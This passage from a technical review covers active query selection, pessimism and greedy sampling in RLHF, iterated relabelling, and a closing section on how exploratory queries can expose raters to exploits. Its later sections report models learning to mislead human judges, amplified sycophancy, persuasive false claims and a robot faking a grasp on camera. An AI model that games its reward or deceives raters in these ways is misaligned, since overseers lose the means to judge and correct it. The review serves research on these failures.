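AE-Borda needed several changes to work with language models. A random string of text would lose to almost any answer, so AE-Borda-DPO draws the opponent from the fine-tuned starting model instead. That model is still a weak opponent once the policy has improved, so Li and Yan's warning about such comparisons applies. To estimate uncertainty, the method switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the probability of a response varies. From a large batch of prompts, it keeps those with the largest gaps. For each one, it samples several responses from the current policy and asks about the one with the highest optimistic estimate.

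The method drops the pessimistic final step. It updates the policy with DPO after each batch of labels and returns the final policy unchanged. The same model therefore generates the exploratory responses and answers users, although the query rule still picks the most optimistic of its samples.

Mehta and colleagues trained three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the rater and the related GPT-4o as the judge. AE-Borda-DPO achieved a higher win rate against the starting model than random selection did, mainly late in training, and they report an improvement of over 13%. The results were noisy because the cost of each run limited how many times they could repeat it.

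Mehta and colleagues also used questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the labels ranked a correct answer above silence and silence above a wrong answer. The win rate barely improved, as they expected, since learning some trivia doesn't help with other trivia. AE-Borda-DPO learned to stay silent somewhat more often on questions it would have got wrong. But both methods rarely stayed silent, because few of the responses they sampled for labelling were empty, so optimism about sampled responses could do little to teach silence.

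### Can good queries replace pessimism?

Das and colleagues prove that the final policy doesn't need pessimism if the queries are chosen well. Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, searches all prompts and pairs of responses for the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. It asks a rater to compare the two responses, updates its reward estimate and repeats. At the end, it averages the estimates from all rounds and, for each prompt, deploys the response with the highest estimated reward. The shortfall on the worst prompt again shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

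This works because the algorithm never leaves a large gap in the data. It always picks the most uncertain pair, so the pair formed by the best response and the one it will eventually deploy can be no more uncertain than the pair it picks. Plain maximisation failed in the earlier examples because a fixed dataset left some responses almost untested, whereas this algorithm seeks out such responses.

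The same reasoning applies to AE-Borda. Let U be the highest upper bound on a given prompt and L the highest lower bound. The response with the highest estimate has an estimate of at least L and an upper bound of at most U, so its lower bound is at most U − L below its estimate. Its true score is therefore at least L − (U − L), and its shortfall is at most 2 × (U − L). The pessimistic choice has a shortfall of at most U − L. Once queries have reduced U − L to 0.1 on every prompt, choosing pessimistically lowers the guaranteed maximum shortfall from 0.2 to 0.1.

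Both results require that the learner can query every response it might deploy. A language model has far too many possible responses for this. Developers can ask only about responses that some model has sampled, and later optimisation may reach others that no query could have included. Pessimism is still useful for those responses, however good the queries were.

Das and colleagues also show how learning can fail without active selection. They construct N prompts, where labels on all but one give the learner the same information, and the remaining prompt requires different information. If a learner labels T prompts at random and maximises the estimated reward, it chooses the wrong response on that remaining prompt with a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that probability is at least 98%, and the wrong response's reward is about 9.2 lower than the right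 one's. But regret here is the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001, so the example matters mainly to developers who care about rare failures.

Das and colleagues' method did better than random selection in two experiments with small language models. In the first, a sentiment classifier rated film reviews. The reward model was more accurate after training on 5% of the comparisons, chosen actively, than on 40% chosen at random. The resulting policy won 60% of comparisons against one trained with random selection. In the second, a reward model rated assistant dialogues. The win rate was the same, but they had filled the training set with close comparisons to make careful selection important. The final policies in both experiments also kept a KL penalty, which is a crude form of caution.

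Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the combination of prompt, response pair and rater that shrinks the region of plausible reward weights fastest. With two weights, the region is an ellipse, and they minimise its area. After querying, they keep the pessimistic step, using Zhu and colleagues' max-min rule to find the policy with the best worst-case value over this region.

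A rater who is less sensitive to differences in reward can be more informative. Suppose that one response has a reward 2 higher than another. An ordinary rater, who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, prefers the better response 88% of the time, while a rater three times as sensitive prefers it 99.8% of the time. The Fisher information in a label is proportional to sensitivity² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the better response. This gives 0.105 for the ordinary rater and 0.022 for the sensitive one. The ordinary rater is almost five times as informative about this pair because the sensitive rater's answer is nearly certain in advance. If the two responses were equally good, the sensitive rater would be nine times as informative. The calculation assumes that all errors are random and occur with a known frequency, so it does not justify consulting raters who all make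 the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues prove that their policy's average shortfall also shrinks roughly as 1/√T. To show why they use pessimism, they compare it with plain maximisation in a simulation with four actions. As the data grew, the pessimistic policy's shortfall fell, while that of plain maximisation stayed constant. But the simulation drew its data at random and deliberately left out the best action. It therefore shows that pessimism helps when the data are missing important actions, which active queries are supposed to prevent.

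Their test on language models used human ratings of real answers. Reward models were trained on 5,000 selected comparisons, then used to pick the answer with the highest predicted reward from two to four options per question, without any pessimism. The picked answers had an average human rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when the comparisons were selected at random and 66.2 with a version of Das and colleagues' method. With larger batches of queries, the advantage over random selection was only 0.5 points.

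None of these methods has the same final step in its theorem as in its language-model experiments.

| Method | What it asks about | Final policy in the theorem | Final policy with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Borda | Most optimistic response on the prompt with the largest gap | Highest lower bound | Ordinary DPO policy |
| Active Preference Optimization | Most uncertain pair | Highest estimated reward | Highest estimated reward with a KL penalty |
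| Dual Active Learning | Most informative pair and rater | Best worst-case value | Highest estimated reward |

### Two policies for robots with known rewards

*Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a full separation, using simulated robots. In its approach, called Offline-to-Online-to-Offline training, an exploration policy earns the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus is the prediction error that Yu and colleagues later turned into a penalty. When the interaction budget runs out, a second policy trains from scratch on all the recorded data, using only the task reward and a pessimistic method designed for fixed datasets.

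A small maze shows how the two policies differ. The robot starts with recordings that reach the goal by a long path over a wall, but a shorter path runs under it. Without an exploration bonus, the robot keeps to the long path. With a large enough bonus, it explores the whole area and sometimes reaches the goal from below, but it keeps wandering because the bonus for unexplored places is still larger than the reward for reaching the goal. None of its recorded paths is optimal, but the second policy learns the short path by combining pieces of them.

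Mark and colleagues added their approach to three existing learning methods. IQL and Cal-QL learn first from recorded data and then by trial and error, while RLPD learned here without recorded data. The scores are averages across tasks.

| Comparison | Tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Six manipulation tasks | 66.7 | 84.3 | 26% |
| Cal-QL | The same six, mostly with less training | 65.6 | 75.0 | 14% |
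| RLPD with an exploration bonus | Two walking and running tasks | 27.5 | 73.0 | 165% |

The first two gains combine the effects of the bonus and the separation, because the original IQL and Cal-QL had no bonus. These gains were also uneven, with Cal-QL doing worse on two of the six tasks. The third comparison comes closer to isolating the separation, because the original already had a bonus. RLPD never reached the goal without one. But for these hard tasks, Mark and colleagues also trained the second policy on successful moments more often than they occurred in the data, which probably explains some of the improvement.

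Their ablations help to explain the gains:

- The bonus did not fade during training. In one maze it even grew, so the exploration policy never settled down to the task.
- On the same data, the second policy did better than the exploration policy, including on a task where adding the bonus had made the exploration policy worse.
- A second policy that was trained from scratch but kept the bonus did much worse. A fresh start alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.
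- A second policy trained with TD3, a standard method without pessimism, failed on both tasks tested. Its estimates of future reward grew out of control, although it had exactly the same data.

The last result is the most direct evidence that a separate final policy needs caution, but TD3 and IQL differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. Other researchers had suggested that pessimism can be unnecessary if exploration covers enough of the environment. Mark and colleagues reply that the environments they used were too large for exploration to do this. A language model's space of responses is larger still, so their reply is more relevant to RLHF than the earlier suggestion.

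Much of the rest carries over less easily to RLHF. In the simulator, every visit to a new place returns its true reward, so the pessimistic method only has to guard against errors about places the robot has not tried. RLHF has only a learned reward, based on labels that may be wrong. If a spot in the maze wrongly gave a reward, more visits would make the second policy more confident that it should go there. Separating the policies removes the exploration bonus from the deployed one, but the errors in the labels collected during exploration remain.

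A robot that has to visit unfamiliar places to learn about them needs a policy that seeks them out, and the exploration bonus distorts that policy. Developers of language models can instead sample many responses from an ordinary policy and explore through their choice of which responses to query, so training a separate policy for deployment may remove much less distortion.

### Separation with a learned reward

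*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines exploratory queries with a cautious final policy when the reward has to be learned. It uses recordings of simulated robots that include no reward data. Several reward functions, each fitted to the preference labels collected so far, give different estimates of how valuable each recorded sequence is. The query rule picks the two sequences for which a pair of these estimates disagrees most about how much better one sequence is than the other. The queries therefore focus on long-term value rather than the reward at each step.

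Once no more labels are available, OPRIDE trains a policy on the recordings with the average learned reward. To make the policy cautious, it lowers the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of future rewards, where the value estimates disagree most. If a move leads to a situation worth 10, that future counts as 9.9 with an ordinary factor of 0.99 but as 7 with a factor of 0.7. The smaller factor reduces the incentive to pursue large but doubtful future rewards.

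With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative. On six mazes, the scores were 56.8 and 52.8. Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE's components on seven robot-arm tasks. The averages below are calculated from their results for each task.

| Queries | Final policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with neither component | Ordinary discount | 45.8 |
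| Random | Cautious discount | 58.1 |
| Largest disagreement about reward | Cautious discount | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE's exploratory rule | Cautious discount | 83.5 |

With random queries, the cautious discount added about 12 points and helped on six of the seven tasks. Exploratory queries added another 25 points. Choosing queries by disagreement about the reward, as many active methods do, was no better than choosing at random. No run paired exploratory queries with an ordinary discount, so the comparison does not show whether caution still helps with exploratory queries.

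Their theorem bounds the average shortfall of the policies that generated the queries, using the conversion from cumulative to simple regret. It doesn't cover the cautious discount, so it doesn't settle this question either. One part of the bound shrinks with the number of recordings and another with the number of labels, so plentiful recordings can reduce the need for labels but not remove it.

The scores also need a baseline, because a policy that stays close to recordings of competent behavior can do well even with a meaningless reward. Yang and colleagues trained the same learning method with a reward of zero everywhere. On an object-pushing task, this baseline scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1, so the labels contributed little there. On a sweeping task, it scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the learned reward can matter a great deal when imitation is not enough.

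## Can a single policy do both jobs?

Using separate policies for querying and deployment requires either confidence bounds, which are hard to construct for large neural networks, or an extra round of training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that developers need neither. It proves that the plain reward estimate can guide both label collection and the final policy, and that the final policy's shortfall then shrinks as fast with more data as it does under optimistic and pessimistic methods. The result depends on a strong KL penalty and on a reward model that can represent what raters want, and developers can't take either for granted.

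### Why the plain estimate can be enough

In each round of the online algorithm, the current policy generates one response to a prompt, the reference policy generates another, and a rater compares them. The learner refits the reward function to all the labels so far, and the next policy maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues call this greedy because it uses the estimated reward without adding a bonus or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, though the policy still samples its responses at random.

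The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η × reward), where η = 1/β, then divides by the average of this factor under the reference policy so that the probabilities sum to one. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor and its average both lie between 1 and exp(η). The best policy therefore gives each response between 1/exp(η) and exp(η) times its reference probability, whatever the true rewards are. Without a KL penalty there is no such limit, because the best policy might always produce a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

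This limit gives some of the benefit of optimism, because a good response that the learner underrates keeps appearing in queries, and new labels can correct the estimate. It also gives some of the benefit of pessimism, because the policy cannot move all its probability to responses that are nearly absent from the data.

Buckman and colleagues' example shows the second effect. In that example, plain maximisation almost always chose a bad action that had succeeded on its only trial. Suppose the reference policy collected the data, so it takes the well-tested good action about 91% of the time. Maximising the same estimates with a KL penalty raises this to about 96% when η = 1 and 99.9% when η = 10. The lucky bad actions receive most of the probability only if the penalty is extremely weak, as at η = 1,000, where they receive about 96%.

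A KL penalty also makes small errors cause little loss. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and η = 1. If the learner overrates one by 0.2, the policy chooses it 55% of the time instead of 50%, and the loss is about 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss to about 0.00125, a quarter as much. The loss grows with the square of the error because the policy is near the maximum of a smooth objective. Typical errors shrink as 1/√n with n labels, so the loss shrinks as 1/n.

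For the online algorithm, the regret after T rounds is at most proportional to

exp(η) × d × log(N × T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how complex they are, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. For a fixed set of past comparisons, the number needed for a shortfall of at most ε is

6η × exp(2η + 1) × C × log(N/δ) / ε.

Here C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses, and it equals 1 if that policy generated all the responses in the data. Halving ε doubles the number of comparisons needed, whereas it quadruples the number under the 1/√T guarantees in the previous section. The guarantees are not directly comparable, because this one includes the KL penalty in the policy's performance.

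Wu and colleagues prove similar results for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such preferences, the learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, after accounting for the KL penalties.

### The price of a weak penalty

The factor exp(η) does not depend on the amount of data, so statements about how fast regret grows omit it, but it can still determine whether a guarantee is useful. The last column below uses the formula for past comparisons, with 1,000 candidate reward functions, C = 1, 95% confidence and a shortfall of at most 0.01.

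| η | Largest factor by which a probability can change | Highest probability for a response the reference policy gives once in 1,000 answers | Comparisons that guarantee the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 120,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 20 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 96% | 78 trillion |

The guarantee is strongest when training can improve the policy least. At η = 1, training can hardly make a rare excellent answer more common, and by a standard inequality, the untrained reference policy already falls short of the best policy by at most 0.125. At η = 10, training could turn the rare answer into the usual one, but the guarantee requires an impossible number of labels. These are worst-case figures, and a real problem may need far fewer labels.

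The proofs also give somewhat looser bounds than the headline one. For the online algorithm with Bradley-Terry preferences, the factor in the proof is not exp(η) but exp(2η), which is about 485 million at η = 10. For general preferences, the factor reaches exp(9η), which is about 8,100 even at η = 1.

When rewards are restricted to between 0 and 1, the best response can beat the worst at most 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that in practice one response often beats another almost every time, which requires a much wider range. A wider range increases the largest factor, which becomes exp(R × η) for a range of R. With a range of 5, a response can win 99.3% of comparisons, but the factor is about 148 even when β = 1.

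Wu and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic methods avoid the extra factor, and leave open whether a better proof could remove it for greedy sampling. Li and Yan give a reason to think that it can reflect a real weakness of greedy sampling. In their second example, comparisons with a weak reference policy left two good responses unranked for exponentially many rounds, and greedy sampling also takes one response in every query from the reference policy. However, they proved their lower bounds for optimistic algorithms, not for greedy sampling.

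The simulations are inconclusive because they used only six possible responses and values of η from 1 to 3. At η = 1, greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret curves, though greedy sampling's regret was slightly higher. The main practical advantage of greedy sampling is that it needs no bonus, which can take a lot of computation to calculate.

### Learning only which response is best

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that the usual regret bounds understate how quickly greedy methods learn. Those bounds measure how closely the policy matches the best stochastic policy, including the probabilities it gives to responses that are not the best. Kang instead measures the loss from always giving the response that the learned reward ranks first. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues.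 When the comparisons are collected in advance from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The proof assumes that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats every other by a fixed margin. A candidate then either ranks the right responses first or causes some minimum loss. Candidates that cause such a loss predict raters' choices measurably worse, and the chance that one of them still fits the labels best falls exponentially with the number of labels.

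In a simulation with six responses, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100, but Kang had searched for a problem with a margin of at least 0.2 and used the 47th candidate. A language model can usually phrase its best answer in many nearly equivalent ways, so a fixed margin is unlikely. Confusing two such phrasings adds little regret, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The fixed limit on online regret still grows exponentially with η.

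This result supports using one reward estimate more than it supports using one policy, because a random policy collects the comparisons while a deterministic rule chooses the response for users. If the deterministic rule also chose the queries, it might never select an underrated response again, and the bounded-ratio argument would no longer apply. The result is therefore compatible with a simple way of separating querying from deployment that needs no confidence bounds.

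### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to other measures of distance between policies and studies two ways of choosing queries. The first is an optimistic algorithm that compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Under a KL penalty, its regret bound lacks the exp(η) factor that appears in the bound for greedy sampling.

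The second method favours responses whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed slightly, because errors in those estimates distort the policy most. With a KL penalty, this sensitivity is proportional to the response's current probability, apart from a rescaling that affects all responses alike. Sampling from the current policy therefore already concentrates queries on these responses, which helps to explain why greedy sampling works.

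Under other penalties, the two distributions differ. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. With a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL alone, sampling by sensitivity gives them about 73% and 27%. The querying policy should then be less concentrated than the deployed one.

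The full method uses this distribution for at most half of its queries. For the rest, it draws one response from a version tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones, in case the estimates are badly wrong. The method therefore separates querying from deployment even under a KL penalty. With enough labels, the deployed policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/T. In simulations with ten possible responses, the method did best, though greedy sampling was competitive.

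### Does relabelling new outputs cure reward hacking?

The guarantees above assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates. Under that assumption, errors come only from a lack of data, and more labels will eventually correct them. Suppose instead that answers improve up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. After training on short answers, it rewards length, so the policy writes 400 words. If developers retrain it only on these long answers, it rewards brevity, and the policy becomes too brief. More labels from either range reduce the uncertainty about the amount per word, but the model still cannot represent a peak at 200 words.

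*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this feedback between a policy and its reward model. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs will determine the labels for the next one. A policy trained to account for this would avoid overrated responses, because new labels on them would lower its future reward. In the failure the paper calls alignment collapse, a policy trained the ordinary way exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on its outputs reinforces those errors.

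In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network retrained on the 50 most recent samples. With ordinary retraining, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. It reached the peak when a modified version of retraining lowered overestimated rewards, but that correction used the true reward, which developers do not have. This collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network could make ordinary retraining work much better.

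Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction that developers could use, based on how predictions change between two successive reward models. If the latest labels made a response look worse, the reward model had probably been overrating it. They used the correction to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, and another model compared its answers to 817 questions with those of a policy trained in the ordinary way. The corrected model won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with direct access to the simulated rater's preferences won 440 and lost 256, so estimating the error from successive reward models captured only part of the possible gain.

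Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of feedback training on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the simulated rater labelled them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the bounded-ratio argument gives no useful protection here.

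Repeated labelling helped, but the benefit depended on three choices:

- **Preference data.** Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also beat a single round but did not match pooling.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models did little better than using the latest one. Ensembles, including a version that took the lowest score, improved substantially with reward models of 160 million parameters and came close to pooling.
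- **Starting policy.** Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the last policy worked badly because its outputs had become less varied and it could not recover from earlier reward hacking.

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds with restarts, it stayed positive at the same distance. But the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every design, with the rewards from the learned and simulated raters still diverging when the policy moved far enough.

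Restarting the policy partly separates the two jobs. The old policy generates the queries, often after it has begun to exploit the reward model, and developers then discard it but keep the labels. A new policy learns from those labels without inheriting the old one's behavior, much as Mark and colleagues' second robot policy learned from exploratory recordings. When Wolf and colleagues let one policy continue through all the rounds, its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The same simulated rater supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment could not show the effect of systematically wrong labels.

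### Can cautious initial training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative initial training was associated with more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average of three learned reward models, while checking its answers to school-level mathematics problems. The versions' scores for cumulative hacking damage were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

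They suggest that conservative training makes outputs less varied, so the reward models disagree more and the policy has more errors to exploit. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the entropy of the initial policies, a measure of how varied their outputs are, was nearly the same in all three cases (0.81 to 0.82), and the mathematical argument in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, contrary to their explanation. The more conservative policies' responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

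The damage score is hard to interpret as well. It divides the learned reward and the mathematics accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and adds up only the positive differences. The difference was mostly negative, and in the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million. A number that large could arise if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide later results by a tiny constant. In that case, the three damage scores would not be comparable.

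Three scores would also fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. And β influenced the strength of the KL penalty during later training, so the experiment did not vary the initial training alone. The paper raises a reasonable concern about starting from a policy with too little variety, but Wolf and colleagues provide better evidence for it. The result has little bearing on pessimism in the sense used here, since it concerns closeness to a reference policy rather than lower scores for uncertain responses.

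### When one policy is enough

A single policy is reasonable if the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often, the KL penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards, and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences. Adjusting the tone of a capable chatbot might meet these conditions. Ordinary samples would then contain most of the useful comparisons. This fits the finding in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection added little for modern language models.

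The case for a single policy is weaker when good answers are rare. If the reference policy gives an excellent kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a query with two ordinary samples includes one about once in 500 queries. If a developer samples 100 candidates for each query, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is excellent, and the developer could use a good acquisition rule to select it for a rater. With a weak KL penalty, greedy sampling could eventually make such answers common, but its guarantee might then require a very large number of labels.

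A single policy also gives users the same varied responses that make its queries informative. In the earlier example, the best policy under the estimated rewards with β = 1 gives C 19% of the time, even though C looks clearly worst. Sampling C helps check whether its estimated reward is wrong, but A or B would serve most users better. Developers can avoid this problem without confidence bounds by sampling widely for raters and choosing only highly rated responses for users. If a bad answer could do serious harm, they still need a penalty for uncertainty.

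## Do exploratory queries expose raters to exploits?

Exploratory queries can expose raters to exploits, but nobody seems to have measured how often. An exploratory query shows a person an unusual response that the reward model may overrate. If it is overrated, the person's label corrects the reward model when they notice the flaw and reinforces the error when they miss it. Some experiments suggest that training on human feedback produces responses that people misjudge more often. Researchers dispute the best known of these experiments, and none of the experiments tested an acquisition rule.

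### Repairing an error or planting one

A reward-model exploit is a response that the reward model overrates but a careful human would reject. The usual fix is to show such responses to raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained some game-playing agents with comparisons collected throughout training and others with comparisons collected only at the start. Without later labels, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies, because the learned reward captured only part of the goal. Labels on the agent's newer behaviour prevented this kind of exploitation.

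*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a rule that picks the pairs of answers whose winner the model predicts with the most certainty. The rule found many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, and labels on these pairs improved the model. But the source of the labels also defined which answers were right, so no label could be wrong. With fallible raters, the same rule would also find pairs on which the model is right and the rater is wrong.

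A rater exploit is a response that the human rater also overrates. In the earlier example, A has a lower bound of 0.9, while B has an estimated reward of 1.3 and a lower bound of 0.5. Suppose B's true reward is only 0.2, but raters keep preferring it because it looks excellent. Their labels raise its estimate to 1.5 and reduce its uncertainty to 0.1. B's lower bound is now 1.4, so the pessimistic policy deploys it, and users get a reward of 0.2 instead of the 1.0 A would have given them.

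Without the queries, caution would have protected users from B. Now A's upper bound of 1.1 is below B's lower bound, so the choice between them looks settled. The labels are the same as they would be if B really were better, so they give the developers no reason to check again.

### When a favourable label is weak evidence

The damage a fooled rater does depends on what the learner assumes about rater error. Suppose B has a 50% chance of being good, and raters prefer a good B to A 90% of the time. The learner assumes they prefer a bad B only 10% of the time, but a bad B is persuasive, and they actually prefer it 70% of the time.

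By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds that B is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9 after each favourable label. The correct factor is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

| Labels | Learner's probability that B is good | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Three favourable | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| Seven favourable, three unfavourable | 0.9998 | 0.18 |

The last row is a typical result of ten labels when B is bad. Further labels make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. But someone who knew the true error rate would conclude from the same ten labels that B is probably bad, because a good response would usually win nine times.

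Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so even a terrible response wins about 5% of its comparisons. This accounts for lapses of attention, but not for a response that most people misjudge.

The table also assumes that raters err independently. Raters who rely on the same shortcut tend to make the same mistake. If a bad B has a 70% chance of fooling every rater and otherwise fools none, the probability that B is good after three favourable labels is only 0.51.

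Querying raters about a persuasive response can be worse than not querying them. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1.0, while response B has a true reward of 1.5 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The developers deploy A unless three independent labels favour B. The table shows how much the queries change the average reward that users receive, compared with never asking about B.

| B replaces A if it wins | Change the learner expects | Actual change |
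|---|---|---|
| All three comparisons | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| At least two of three | +0.23 | −0.07 |

Under the two-of-three rule, querying raters makes the deployed policy worse on average. Querying helps only if a bad B wins less than about 57% of its comparisons.

### Human error before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a language model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers judged these answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct judgements.

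| Task and training reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, while correctness barely changed. Raters spent at least as much time on the trained model's outputs, so they were not making less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

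Raters accepted wrong reading answers less often than the example's 57% break-even rate before training, and more often after it. The comparison is rough because accepting an answer is different from preferring it to another.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether ordinary training would produce such outputs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. Training like this can teach a policy to sound correct but not to be correct. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

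Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the reward model and the policy the full passages and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run, they kept the newer language model and their other changes, but again withheld the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking still did not appear, so the original result depends on more than the shortened passages. They did not rerun the human study or test the other two settings. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

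Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that many companies also shorten long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. With this defense, the result applies only where the reward comes from judges who can't verify the answer. The human error rates still measure how people judged those outputs, but they are a poor guide to how often well-run training produces them.

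### Small biases and persuasive text

Training can exploit raters even when they are wrong less than half the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study raters who slightly favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training with a KL penalty of weight β increases agreement exactly when, under the reference policy, the agreeing answers have a higher average exp(reward/β) than the others.

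For example, suppose that raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief to an otherwise equal correction 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward then favours agreement by 0.5. If 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with the mistaken belief, the trained policy agrees 29% of the time when β = 1 and 97% of the time when β = 0.1. If the reference policy almost never agrees, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

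*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. Satisfaction is a weaker test than Wen and colleagues' error rates, because a person can be satisfied with an answer without judging whether it is true.

More capable models may be harder to judge because they are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations about British policy issues, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. Listeners could barely tell when claims were false. The correlation between a speaker's share of inaccurate claims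 and the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

These participants discussed political questions for a median of 14 minutes with a system instructed to persuade them, whereas a rater usually compares finished responses and expects some of them to be bad. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it did no better than coached debaters. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not protect a reward model, because raters record their labels before the effect fades.

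### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong because the necessary evidence is missing. In the best-known case, from the same project as Christiano and colleagues' paper, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead moved its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. Further labels from the same camera angle would probably have repeated the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

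This is also the closest known case to an exploratory query that fooled a rater. The system measured its uncertainty by the disagreement between several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips where it was most uncertain, but the robot itself was trained to maximise the learned reward. OpenAI does not report whether the choice of queries helped spread the false grasp, helped expose it, or made no difference.

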